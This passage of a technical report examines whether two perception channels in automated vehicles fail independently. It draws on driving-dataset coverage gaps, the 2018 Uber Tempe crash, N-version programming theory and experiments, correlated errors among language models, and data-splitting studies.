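*CROWD* (Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy, 2026) compares the places and hours that 30 driving datasets cover. The table below combines some of its figures with details from *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) and *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023). The last four rows, for releases from 2025 and 2026, also use *Towards Safer Cities* (Kroth, Martinez and Peters, 2026) and *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues, 2026), which introduces KITScenes.

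| Dataset | Places | Amount | Classes | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe | 6 hours; 15,000 labelled frames | 8 | Night, rain, objects outside the front view |
| Cityscapes | 50 cities in and around Germany | 25,000 labelled frames | 30 | Night, winter, bad weather |
| BDD100K | New York, San Francisco Bay Area, others | 1,111 hours; 100,000 labelled frames | 10 | Lidar and radar data |
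| nuScenes | Boston, Singapore | 5.5 hours; 40,000 labelled frames | 23 | Objects that no lidar or radar point hits |
| Waymo Open | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View | 11.3 hours | 4 | Separate classes for rare road users |
| Argoverse 2 (Sensor) | Six US cities | 4.2 hours or slightly more | 30 | Objects over 5 m from the drivable area |
| TruckScenes (2025) | Europe | 747 scenes | 27 | Most city traffic |
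| NVIDIA Physical AI (2025) | 25 countries | 1,727 hours | None public | Object labels |
| KITScenes (2026) | Three German cities | 11.8 hours | 29 for road features, 120 for signs | Other countries |
| CROWD (2026) | 238 countries and territories | 36,204 hours | 80, labelled by a model | Crashes, lidar data |

The first six datasets come mostly from the United States and Germany, and none lists a location in Africa, South America or India. Datasets from other regions exist, such as D²-City from China and IDD-X from the Hyderabad region. The large NVIDIA release is broader, but NVIDIA announced it as covering the United States and two dozen European countries. CROWD, a collection of YouTube dashcam videos, covers far more of the world. However, one detector generated all its object boxes and nobody checked them by hand, so two channels trained on those boxes would share an auto-labeller.

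Datasets with different names can also show the same streets. San Francisco appears in both BDD100K and Waymo Open, and Karlsruhe in both KITTI and KITScenes. Schwarzkopf and colleagues note that OpenLane-V2, a dataset for learning road layouts, reuses sensor recordings from nuScenes and Argoverse 2. A developer who trained one channel on OpenLane-V2 and the other on nuScenes would be training both on some of the same recordings.

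Most of the vehicles used to record these datasets were passenger cars. Kroth and colleagues found no large public dataset from a city bus, and the truck datasets they list show mainly motorways. Cameras on trucks and trams sit higher than those on cars, so pedestrians look different in their images. Low bridges, underpasses and overhanging branches matter for trucks but are largely absent from the data. Annotators also rarely mark temporary changes to the road, such as construction sites.

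Distant objects are scarce too. According to Wilson and colleagues, fewer than 1% of the boxes in Waymo Open, nuScenes and ONCE are more than 75 metres away, compared with about 14% in Argoverse 2. A car travelling at 45 mph covers 75 metres in under four seconds.

### Never recorded, filtered out, or without a class

An object can be missing from a dataset because no recording vehicle passed it. KITTI and Cityscapes contain no night driving, for example, so neither shows a pedestrian lit only by headlights. The remedy is to drive at other times or in other places. Wilson and colleagues report, for instance, that motorcycles and mopeds are 15 times as frequent in Miami as in Detroit.

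Selection rules remove other objects that the sensors did record. The nuScenes team selected 15 hours of driving from a larger collection, then picked 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each. They looked for "interesting" scenes, including ambulances, animals and jaywalkers, which probably made these more common in the dataset than on the road. This kind of selection can fill gaps, but only for things that somebody thought to look for. Alam and colleagues excluded crashes and their aftermath from CROWD, because they wanted ordinary driving and people tend to share dashcam clips of unusual events. A detector trained on CROWD alone would therefore have few examples of people lying in the road after a collision.

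Labelling rules can also exclude objects that are visible in the recordings. In nuScenes, annotators labelled an object only if at least one lidar or radar point fell on it. A distant pedestrian who is visible to the camera but missed by both lidar and radar therefore gets no label, and a camera network trained on the dataset may learn to miss the same people the lidar misses. This probably affects mainly distant, small or partly hidden objects.

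In the third kind of gap, the object is in the recordings but the label list has no class for it. *Argoverse* (2019) had a class called "Other Mover" for movable objects that fitted no other class. It defined a pedestrian as a person who is not driving or riding in or on a vehicle, so whether a wheelchair user counted depended on whether the annotator considered a wheelchair a vehicle. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) describes similar uncertainty in the car industry over whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian.

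A benchmark can also leave out classes that annotators labelled. The nuScenes annotators used 23 classes, but the detection task scores only ten. A developer who follows the benchmark may merge or drop the other 13, leaving the model with no class for some objects that the annotators labelled.

These differences affect what a developer can do about a gap. More driving will not help if the same rule discards the new recordings. If the developer has kept the raw data, searching it again or relabelling it with a longer class list may be enough. Simulation could also add some of the missing examples.

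### The chance that two datasets miss the same object

Suppose an object is visible in a fraction f of all frames, and a dataset contains n independently chosen frames. The object is missing from every frame with probability

**P(absent) = (1 − f)ⁿ.**

If an object appears in 1 of 100,000 frames, the probability that a dataset of 40,000 frames lacks it is 0.99999⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67. The probability that two separately collected datasets of this size both lack it is 0.67² ≈ 0.45. Two datasets with no shared cause would therefore still often have the same gap, because the object is rare. With the second dataset, the chance that at least one channel has an example rises from 33% to 55%.

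This calculation is too optimistic for driving data because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The 40,000 labelled frames in nuScenes come from 1,000 scenes. If the object stays visible throughout any scene it appears in, the dataset has 1,000 chances to include it, not 40,000.

| Assumption | Absent from one dataset | Absent from both |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 independent frames | 0.67 | 0.45 |
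| 1,000 scenes, object visible throughout a scene | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| A rule in both datasets excludes the object | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows are limits, and an object visible for part of a scene falls between them. Selecting interesting scenes can improve the second row only slightly. If selection makes the object ten times as likely to appear in a scene, a single dataset still has a 0.90 probability of lacking it. If the datasets share a rule that excludes the object, they will all lack it, however large they are.

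A larger dataset helps much more when there is no such rule. NVIDIA says its dataset has 310,895 clips of 20 seconds each. Under the whole-scene assumption, an object that appears in one of every 100,000 clips would have only a 0.04 probability of being missing from the dataset. But the expected number of clips showing it is about three, which is unlikely to be enough to train a detector.

Label counts have the same weakness as frame counts. In Argoverse 2, 26 of the 30 classes have at least 6,000 boxes each, which Wilson and colleagues consider enough for training and testing. The annotators labelled ten frames per second in 15-second scenes, so one object can account for 150 boxes, and 6,000 boxes could show as few as 40 different wheelchairs.

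### How models perform where data is scarce

Wilson and colleagues report that detectors on the Argoverse 2 leaderboard in December 2022 performed poorly on wheelchairs, strollers, dogs and e-scooters, even though these classes had enough labels for the benchmark to include them. Their description does not give a miss rate for wheelchair users, and newer detectors may do better.

The usual scores give developers little reason to work on such classes. If a benchmark averages precision over 26 classes, raising precision on one rare class from zero to 50% improves the average by only 1.9 percentage points. In nuScenes, the 13 classes outside the detection task do not affect the score. A test set taken from the same collection as the training data also tends to have the same gaps.

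A more direct test would be to run both channels' camera models on the companion dataset, nuImages, and count how often they miss the same children or wheelchair users. According to *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023), nuImages labels distinguish adults, children, wheelchairs and personal mobility devices, and the training and validation sets contain about 166,000 labelled people. The dataset has only camera images, so this test would not work for a lidar channel.

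A test of distance estimation gives clearer evidence that a gap in the data can affect many models in the same way. Schwarzkopf and colleagues used lidar with a range of over 400 metres to check several models that estimate distances from camera images. All systematically underestimated long distances, starting between 75 and 125 metres depending on the model. The researchers attribute this to training data dominated by nearby lidar measurements. Distant points are also harder to judge from a camera, so the data may not explain the whole error. Still, a second such model would have been a poor check on the first, because both would have underestimated long distances.

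### The Tempe crash and an assumption about crossings

Sometimes the data includes a situation that the system's design does not allow for. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes in detail what the software did.

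Radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle. Lidar then classified her alternately as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the class changed, the software discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It detected an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, as designed, to avoid reacting to false alarms. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

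The software predicted an object's path partly from a typical goal for its class. It normally assigned a vehicle in a lane the goal of continuing along that lane, but it assigned no such goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The software might still predict that they would cross, but only if it tracked them continuously as pedestrians.

News coverage described the limitation more strongly. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude Toward Safety* says that the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. One passage in the NTSB report also links the failed classification to the missing crosswalk. But the report's analysis says that the system could detect and identify pedestrians, and lacked only jaywalking as a possible goal for them. The software clearly had no goal for people crossing away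 from a crosswalk, but it is less clear that this was also why it failed to classify the victim as a pedestrian.

Uber's test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators said they occasionally met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Uber trained the operators for such situations. The NTSB did not blame a lack of recordings. Uber's written limits for testing in Tempe covered speed, road type, weather and road conditions, but did not exclude these pedestrians. In effect, the software had a narrower operational design domain (ODD) than the one Uber was testing it in.

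An assumption like this resembles a missing class in a dataset, since the event happens on the road but the system has no way to represent it. More sensors would not have removed the assumption, because a single piece of software combined the data from the car's lidar, radar and cameras and predicted everyone's path.

Two fully separate channels could make the same mistake if their developers worked from one ODD document that placed pedestrians only at crossings. Each team might then select recordings near crosswalks, and neither training set would contain many people crossing elsewhere. The method Kroth and colleagues propose for planning new recordings has a similar limit. It lists what the ODD should contain, compares that list with existing datasets and uses maps to find suitable places to record, so a planner can find a gap only if the missing item is on the list.

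The test car did have a system based on different assumptions, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians but switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. These results may be too favourable because the simulation assumed ideal sensors. However, Britain's Thatcham Research also found that a standard car of this model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably.

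After the crash, Uber changed its software to account for jaywalking and to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed. It also left Volvo's braking system on. These changes would not have removed the probable cause the NTSB named, the human operator's distraction by her phone. The board listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

### What company fleets can add

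Car makers and robotaxi companies record far more driving than any public dataset contains. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) cites over 9 billion miles of supervised driving for Tesla and over 100 million autonomous miles for Waymo. If a car met a certain kind of object once every 10 million miles, Tesla's fleet would have met it about 900 times and Waymo's about ten times. That should fill many of the gaps that exist only because an object is rare.

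However, not all miles driven become labelled examples. The paper describes a loop in which software flags wrong predictions or labels, annotators correct them, and the developer retrains the model. Like the labelling tools that direct annotators to low-confidence areas, this loop can miss a model's confident mistakes, although a driver's sudden braking might reveal them. Waymo uses a separate model to flag poor driving, which helps only if that model does not miss the same mistakes.

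Companies with their own fleets may also use public data. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), which describes a model that learns how driving scenes develop, lists NVIDIA's dataset, nuPlan and nuScenes among its training data, alongside Xiaomi's own recordings. The company says these cover city and country roads, motorways, underground garages and several seasons. If another supplier also trained on nuScenes, both companies' models would have learned from some of the same 1,000 scenes, even if their fleet recordings differed.

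Mileage figures don't show outsiders which recordings a company kept, which classes it labelled or how many different wheelchair users its training data contains. Outsiders can still observe how the finished cars drive, for example in the *PAVE* (2025) dataset, which has over 100 hours of automated driving by production cars from makers including Tesla, NIO and XPeng. But an object visible for one second in every 100,000 would appear for only about four seconds in 100 hours.

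## Why do models trained on separately collected data fail on the same inputs?

Two channels can fail on the same inputs even if their developers recorded, selected and labelled all the data separately. Some inputs, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes at night, are hard for almost any model. If the first channel fails, the input is probably one of the hard ones, so the second channel is more likely to fail too. Researchers worked out this argument in the 1980s for ordinary software written by teams that had no contact with each other.

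### Hard inputs make independent versions fail together

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained in a NASA report, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, why separately written versions would not fail independently, although advocates of the method had expected them to.

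Their model starts from all the versions that a development process could have produced. The difficulty function θ(x) is the share of those versions that fail on input x. (In the journal version, Eckhardt and Lee call it the intensity of coincident errors.) If a developer draws two versions independently, both fail on input x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that the system meets gives

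**P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).**

E[θ] is the average failure rate of a single version, so E[θ]² is the rate at which two versions would fail together if their failures were independent over all inputs. The variance of θ is positive unless every input is equally hard. Two versions can therefore fail independently on each input and still have correlated failures over all inputs.

In the following example, most inputs are easy and 1% are very hard:

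| Inputs | θ | Added to one version's failure rate | Added to the joint failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy 90% | 0.001 | 0.09% | 0.0001% |
| Harder 9% | 0.02 | 0.18% | 0.0036% |
| Hardest 1% | 0.5 | 0.50% | 0.25% |
| All | | 0.77% | 0.25% |

If the two versions failed independently, both would fail on 0.77% × 0.77% ≈ 0.006% of inputs. The actual rate is about 43 times as high, which means an error correlation of 0.32. The hardest 1% of inputs cause about two thirds of a single version's failures but nearly 99% of the joint failures. Adding a third version from the same process would only halve the rate at which all versions fail together, because it would also fail on half of the hardest inputs.

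In the extreme case, θ, the probability that a randomly chosen model fails on a given input, is either 0 or 1 for every input. The probability that two models both fail, θ², then equals θ, so the second model never corrects the first. Errors in annotation guidelines come close to this case, because nearly every model trained on the resulting labels makes the same mistake.

*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* points out that the quantities in such a model are difficult to estimate. Developers can therefore seldom use the model to calculate a failure rate, and it is mainly useful for explaining why failures coincide.

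### Two processes with different hard inputs

The survey by Baudry and Monperrus (2014), *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity*, distinguishes random diversity, where teams simply work apart, from enforced diversity, where a developer deliberately has them use different designs. Eckhardt and Lee's formula describes the first. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to the second by giving each process its own difficulty function:

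**P(both fail) = E[θ₁θ₂] = E[θ₁]E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂).**

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one process tend to be easy for the other, two versions, one from each process, fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Low sun can blind a camera without affecting a lidar, and a coat that reflects little laser light may be easy to see in a camera image, but dense fog affects both sensors.

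A second process helps more when the two processes have fewer hard inputs in common. In the next table, each channel has the difficulty values from the example above. An input that is among the hardest for only one channel is easy for the other, and the middle 9% is the same for both.

| Share of the hardest 1% in common | Both fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.25% | 43 times |
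| Half | 0.13% | 22 times |
| One tenth | 0.03% | 5 times |
| None | 0.005% | 0.8 times |

The result in the last row is slightly better than independence would give, but the advantage disappears once the channels share about one in 200 of their hardest inputs.

Mixing two processes is still a reasonable choice when nobody knows how their hard inputs overlap. Because (θ₁ − θ₂)² is never negative, E[θ₁θ₂] is at most the average of E[θ₁²] and E[θ₂²]. The two versions in a mixed pair therefore fail together no more often than the average for the two kinds of same-process pair, though they can fail together more often than two versions from the better process.

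### From program versions to trained models

For learned models, a "version" is the model produced by one complete run of the development process. In each run, developers collect a sample of recordings, annotators label it, and a network trains on it from random starting weights. θ(x) is the share of runs whose model fails on x. Applying the term to learned models in this way is useful, but it has several weaknesses.

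**Shared components.** Suppose both channels start from the same pretrained weights, and half of the weights the developer could have chosen lead to models that always miss e-scooters, while the other half lead to models that never do. Then θ for e-scooters is 0.5, and squaring it gives a joint failure probability of 25%. But because the channels share pretrained weights, the probability that both miss e-scooters is actually 50%. Squaring θ is valid only if everything that varies between training runs varies independently for each channel.

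Researchers running a software experiment can recruit more programmers, but nobody can collect nuScenes a hundred more times to see how the resulting models vary. For a large driving dataset, θ therefore remains largely hypothetical.

θ depends on what counts as a failure. A detector may miss a pedestrian at one confidence threshold and find the same pedestrian at a lower one. θ also depends on whether an input is a single frame or a whole encounter, during which the detector gets many chances to find the pedestrian.

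Popov and Strigini (1998), in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*, object that both models describe a randomly chosen pair of versions. A developer has one particular pair, whose failures may overlap much more or much less than average.

Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, offer some evidence on why certain images are hard for many networks. They trained sets of 20 networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and compared the features, or recurring patterns of internal activity, that the networks learned. More networks learned a feature when more images contained it. The networks usually classified images with a few common features correctly and made more errors on images with many rare ones. The minimum overlap between two networks' errors rose with the number of features they shared.

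If this carries over to road scenes, two networks trained in different cities would both first learn what pedestrians usually look like, and both would do poorly on the same unusual-looking pedestrians. However, the subsets in this experiment came from one collection and partly overlapped, so they were less separate than recordings from two fleets.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment and its 2026 replication

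John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known experiment testing independence in 1986. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes its design and repeats the experiment with AI coding agents.

In the original experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs. The individual programs were very reliable, but several failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The researchers rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

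Supporters of N-version programming criticized the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had tested one hypothesis, that failures are statistically independent. Their result did not show that using several versions is useless.

Ron and colleagues kept the specification, the 200 tests and the million inputs, and replaced the students with 23 models in five coding tools. Each model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 resulting configurations, 48 passed the 200 tests.

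At least two of the 48 versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently, an excess of 29 standard deviations. The excess was proportionally larger among versions written in the same language. The 13 Pascal versions had 419 coincident failures, compared with fewer than three expected.

Twenty-seven versions never failed. The other 21 form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these both versions failed on exactly the same inputs. In 87 of those 121 pairs, the two versions came from different coding tools, so changing the tool often didn't change which inputs caused failures.

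Most of the overlap came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the program's 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost on a straight line, the circle through them is far larger than the smallest one. Random inputs seldom expose the mistake, so a version containing it could easily pass 200 tests.

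Two other conditions revealed an ambiguity in the specification. A program could compare an angle with a threshold using either of two methods, which are equivalent in exact arithmetic but sometimes give different results after rounding. Versions that used a different method from the researchers' reference program failed on the inputs where the results differed. These failures depended on how the reference program's developers had read the specification, much as a detector's score depends on who wrote the labelling rules.

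Both experiments used a single small program, so their correlations cannot be applied to perception. But they show that developers working separately, even in different programming languages, can still share a misunderstanding.

### Hatton's case for correlated versions

Ron and colleagues recount the software researcher Les Hatton's argument that using several versions may usefully improve reliability even if their failures are not independent. In the worked example, a system that fails only when both versions fail has a failure rate of 0.25%, compared with 0.77% for a single version. The rate would be 0.006% if the failures were independent, but a developer would still have to eliminate two thirds of a single version's failures to reach 0.25%.

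The replication partly supports Hatton. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three versions and let each group vote. On average, a single version failed on 387 inputs and a group of three failed on 131. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single versions.

However, one version that failed on 10,469 inputs accounts for more than half of the single-version average. The other 47 versions averaged about 173 failures. Much of the benefit of voting therefore came from outvoting one bad program, which a developer might have found by testing longer.

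Voting also helps less than letting either channel trigger the brakes. On an input that half of all versions get wrong, a majority vote among three is wrong half the time, as often as a single version. If more than half get the input wrong, the vote is wrong more often than a single version. In the worked example, a vote among three versions reduces the failure rate only to 0.51%.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured the gain on a wider range of tasks. They had 12 language models write programs in five languages for 224 contest problems and kept the programs that passed three basic tests. The share that passed every test rose from 88% for single programs to 90% with a vote among three and 91% with a vote among five. These gains were 0.43 and 0.44, respectively, of those expected if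 the programs had failed independently. When all the programs in a group came from one model, the fraction fell to about a quarter, so using different models helped.

The advantage of using several versions can shrink as each version improves, although Hatton's argument also assumes that it grows. Suppose better training removes every failure in the worked example except those on the hardest 1% of inputs. A single version then fails on 0.5% of inputs and a pair on 0.25%, so adding the second version reduces the failure rate by a factor of two, compared with three before the improvement.

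A safety case may need to claim more than a useful improvement. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at extremely low failure rates, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to replace an experiment. Gottschalk and colleagues had the same difficulty with perception data.

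### Language models from different companies

The largest comparison of separately developed systems is of language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected from random guessing |
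|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between the two models.

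These percentages measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, which is what matters for a pair of pedestrian detectors. They are evidence against models simply guessing on hard questions, since guessing would spread the wrong answers evenly. Some of the agreement could come from tempting wrong options or from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, accurate models will all be marked wrong for choosing the right answer.

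Shared errors also make one model a less reliable check on another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because wrong answers that matched the grader's counted as correct.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes/no questions whose outcomes were already known. The pairwise correlations between their errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made little difference. Spiro suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning from human feedback and similar architectures as possible causes, but the study cannot separate their effects.

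The correlations are less striking than they look, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all models. Suppose two forecasters know nothing about the events and independently pick numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If half of the events happen, their errors have a correlation of 0.86. A better sign of a common weakness is that all three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Neither the correlations nor these overestimates can be used as ρ in the formulas for two channels, because ρ concerns right and wrong answers.

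### Dependence or difficulty?

If models fail together because some questions are hard, it is debatable whether the models depend on each other. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that the answer depends on what the analyst chooses to count as difficulty.

A reanalysis of the two leaderboards used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. The method then predicts how often each model should be right, and any correlation beyond what these predictions explain counts as dependence. Most models appeared strongly correlated without the difficulty estimates, but including them shrank the correlations considerably and made some slightly negative.

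However, the difficulty estimates come from the same models' answers, so if every model in the comparison makes the same mistake, the method classifies the question as hard. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI models, they found almost no dependence between them, but the dependence reappeared as they added other companies' models. They also prove that a flexible enough notion of difficulty can make any pattern of joint failures look independent.

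Pedestrian detectors would raise the same problem. If all their training labels followed the guideline with no rule for wheelchair users, the analysis would classify wheelchair users as difficult and find no dependence, even though they may be easy to see.

The choice of analysis method does not change how often the vehicle's two channels fail together. In the worked example, an analyst who examined the easy, harder and hardest inputs separately would find no correlation within any group, but both channels would still fail together on 0.25% of all inputs, which is the figure a safety case needs.

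The best remedy depends on whether the inputs are hard in themselves or missing from both training sets. If two camera networks fail together at night because both lack examples of people in the dark, new recordings may be enough, but if darkness itself causes the failures, a different kind of sensor may help more. Adding very different systems to the comparison could help tell these cases apart, since an input that some of them handle easily is not hard in itself. Jo and colleagues recommend using a diverse set of models, justifying the definition of difficulty in advance and checking whether the result holds under other reasonable definitions.

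### How far one dataset can go

In the theoretical paper *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether a developer with one dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail together. Their q, the probability that a model trained on a random sample is wrong on a given input, is the same quantity as θ(x). If t models are each trained on an independent sample, all of them are wrong on that input with probability qᵗ. For two models, averaging q² over all inputs gives Eckhardt and Lee's formula.

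When models share a sample, the result depends on where their errors come from. Take an input with q = 10%:

| Cause of the error | Both wrong, shared sample | Both wrong, separate samples |
|---|---|---|
| One sample in ten lacks the examples needed | 10% | 1% |
| One training run in ten goes wrong, whatever the sample | 1% | 1% |

In the first row, retraining on the same sample does not help, because every model trained on a bad sample fails. In the second row, retraining on the same sample helps as much as training on a new one.

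Cohen and colleagues prove that no training method can in general avoid the first kind of failure. In their example, the shared sample omits a rare group by chance, so none of the models can learn from the data how to treat its members. If the group makes up one in 1,000 cases, each additional 2,300 or so examples reduce the risk of omitting it tenfold.

For the second kind, the proposed learners give nearly the same answer on an input whichever sample they are trained on, as long as the random seed stays fixed. Since the sample hardly affects the answer, the errors must come mostly from the seed, so training again with a new seed produces different errors.

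The guarantee is rather weak for two channels. If r is the chance that such a learner's answer changes from one sample to another, then for at least a fraction 1 − √r of samples, k models trained on the same sample are all wrong with probability at most (2q + √r)ᵏ. With q = 5% and r = 1%, this limit is 4% for two models and holds for at least 90% of samples. Training each model on a separate sample would give 0.25%. Such learners also need much more data, so Cohen and colleagues consider separate samples more practical when a developer needs only a few models.

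Separate samples offer little protection when q is close to 1, as it is when the labels in every sample follow the same false rule. At q = 98%, two models trained on separate samples are both wrong 96% of the time.

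## Does giving each channel its own part of the data make failures independent?

A developer with only one dataset can still give each channel a separate sample by dividing the dataset into parts that share no items. How separate the parts are depends on what counts as an item. If each video frame is an item, two frames recorded a tenth of a second apart can end up in different parts even though they show almost the same scene.

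### What each kind of split separates

Driving data can be split by frame, drive, place, time or fleet:

| Split by | What usually differs between the parts | What both parts usually share |
|---|---|---|
| Random frame | Chance errors in single labels | The same people and vehicles, seconds apart |
| Whole drive | Most individual people and vehicles | Streets, recording vehicles, selection rule |
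| Place | Streets, signs, local traffic | Recording vehicles, selection rule |
| Time | Weather, season, roadworks | Streets, recording vehicles |
| Fleet | Sensors, routes, perhaps the labelling company | The operational design domain |

None of these splits changes the annotation guideline, so any errors in it will affect both parts.

Splitting the data by random frame is the weakest method because near-duplicate frames end up in both parts. The nuScenes dataset has 1,000 scenes with about 40 labelled frames each. If a developer assigned each frame by coin toss, the chance that all of a given scene's frames would land in the same part would be about one in 550 billion. About three quarters of the frames, excluding the first and last of each scene, would have an immediate neighbour in the other part. Both channels would then learn from the same pedestrians in nearly the same poses.

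Gottschalk and colleagues guess that frames are probably highly correlated if the car has moved less than one metre between them, and that little correlation remains after ten metres. At 50 km/h, a camera recording 20 to 30 frames a second takes about 14 to 22 frames in ten metres. While the car waits at a red light, the camera can take hundreds.

A random split can also give both channels the same label error. When software tracks an object through a recording, it can repeat one wrong class label in every frame, and the split gives about half of those frames to each channel.

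If the test set contains frames from drives that are also in the training data, the channels will have been trained on near-copies of the test images, so their measured error rates will probably be too low. A developer can prevent this by assigning each whole drive to one channel or to the test set. Even then, the same junctions may appear in every part of the data, since test fleets often repeat their routes, as Uber's did in Tempe.

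Stricter splits can leave one channel with no examples of a rare object. If four scenes in a dataset show a wheelchair user, a random split by frame gives both channels examples from all four. If the developer assigns whole scenes at random, there is a 12.5% chance that one channel gets none. If the developer splits by city and all four scenes come from Boston, one channel certainly gets none.

Splitting the training data by time can leave a channel untrained for some of the conditions it must handle. In a hypothetical example, one channel learns only from daytime recordings and misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 10% at night. The other learns only from night recordings and has the opposite rates. Half of all pedestrians appear at night, and the channels' misses are independent within each half. As a result, 0.1% of pedestrians are missed by both channels. Each channel misses 5.5% on average,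 so if their misses were independent over all pedestrians, both would miss the same pedestrian in 0.3% of cases. The error correlation ρ is therefore slightly negative.

But two channels trained on all the recordings might each miss only 2% by day and by night. If their misses were independent, their joint miss rate would be 0.04%, and they would still match the specialised pair if their misses were correlated at ρ = 0.03. A low or even negative correlation therefore does not prove that a split has helped.

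### Halving the data for letters and small photographs

Gottschalk and colleagues tested random splits on handwritten letters from the EMNIST collection and on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained the two networks in each pair either on the same images or on disjoint halves. They also varied the architecture, by adding a third convolutional layer to one network, and the method of choosing the random starting weights. They ran each combination ten times.

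Changing the architecture or the starting weights barely affected ρ. Changing the training data affected it more, but each network also became less accurate:

| Images | Training data | Average accuracy | ρ | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Same | 91.2% | 0.71 | 6.5% |
| Letters | Disjoint | 89.7% | 0.58 | 6.5% |
| Photographs | Same | 72.3% | 0.73 | 22% |
| Photographs | Disjoint | 66.1% | 0.66 | 26% |

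We calculated the last column as p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is one minus the average accuracy. For letters, the split lowers the correlation but raises the error rate, and the two effects cancel out. For photographs, the split makes the pair worse. The paper reports a "joint accuracy" of about 93.5% for an ordinary pair trained on the same letters, which matches our calculated 6.5%, but it defines "joint accuracy" in two different ways.

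The drop in accuracy is puzzling. According to the paper, all networks used only half of the training data, so that pairs sharing data would have no advantage. In that case, splitting the data should hardly have changed the accuracy of a single network. If one photograph network in the disjoint pair had learned from the same half as the shared pair and reached 72.3%, the other would have had to score about 60% for the average to be 66.1%, a larger gap than two random halves should produce.

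One possible explanation is that the networks sharing data had twice as much of it, but the paper does not settle this. Even if accuracy had stayed the same and only ρ had changed, splitting the data would have reduced joint errors only modestly, from 6.5% to 5.4% for letters and from 22% to 21% for photographs.

The correlation was highest where the networks were most confident. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the test images into eight equal groups by the two networks' combined uncertainty. For letters in the four most confident groups, ρ was at least 0.96 even when the networks shared no training data. In the least confident group, it was about 0.28 without shared data and 0.45 with it. The confident groups probably contained few errors, and some of these may be cases where both networks were right and the test label was wrong. But if the errors are real, a vehicle could not detect them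 by checking whether either channel was unsure.

The researchers also tried to reduce the correlation by penalising each network during training for giving probability to the other's wrong answers. With a very heavy penalty, ρ fell below 0.3, but average accuracy on letters fell from over 91% to about 72%. At ρ = 0.3, two networks that were each 72% accurate would both be wrong on about 14% of letters, twice as many as without the penalty. A milder penalty reduced ρ to about 0.5 and raised the joint accuracy by almost one percentage point.

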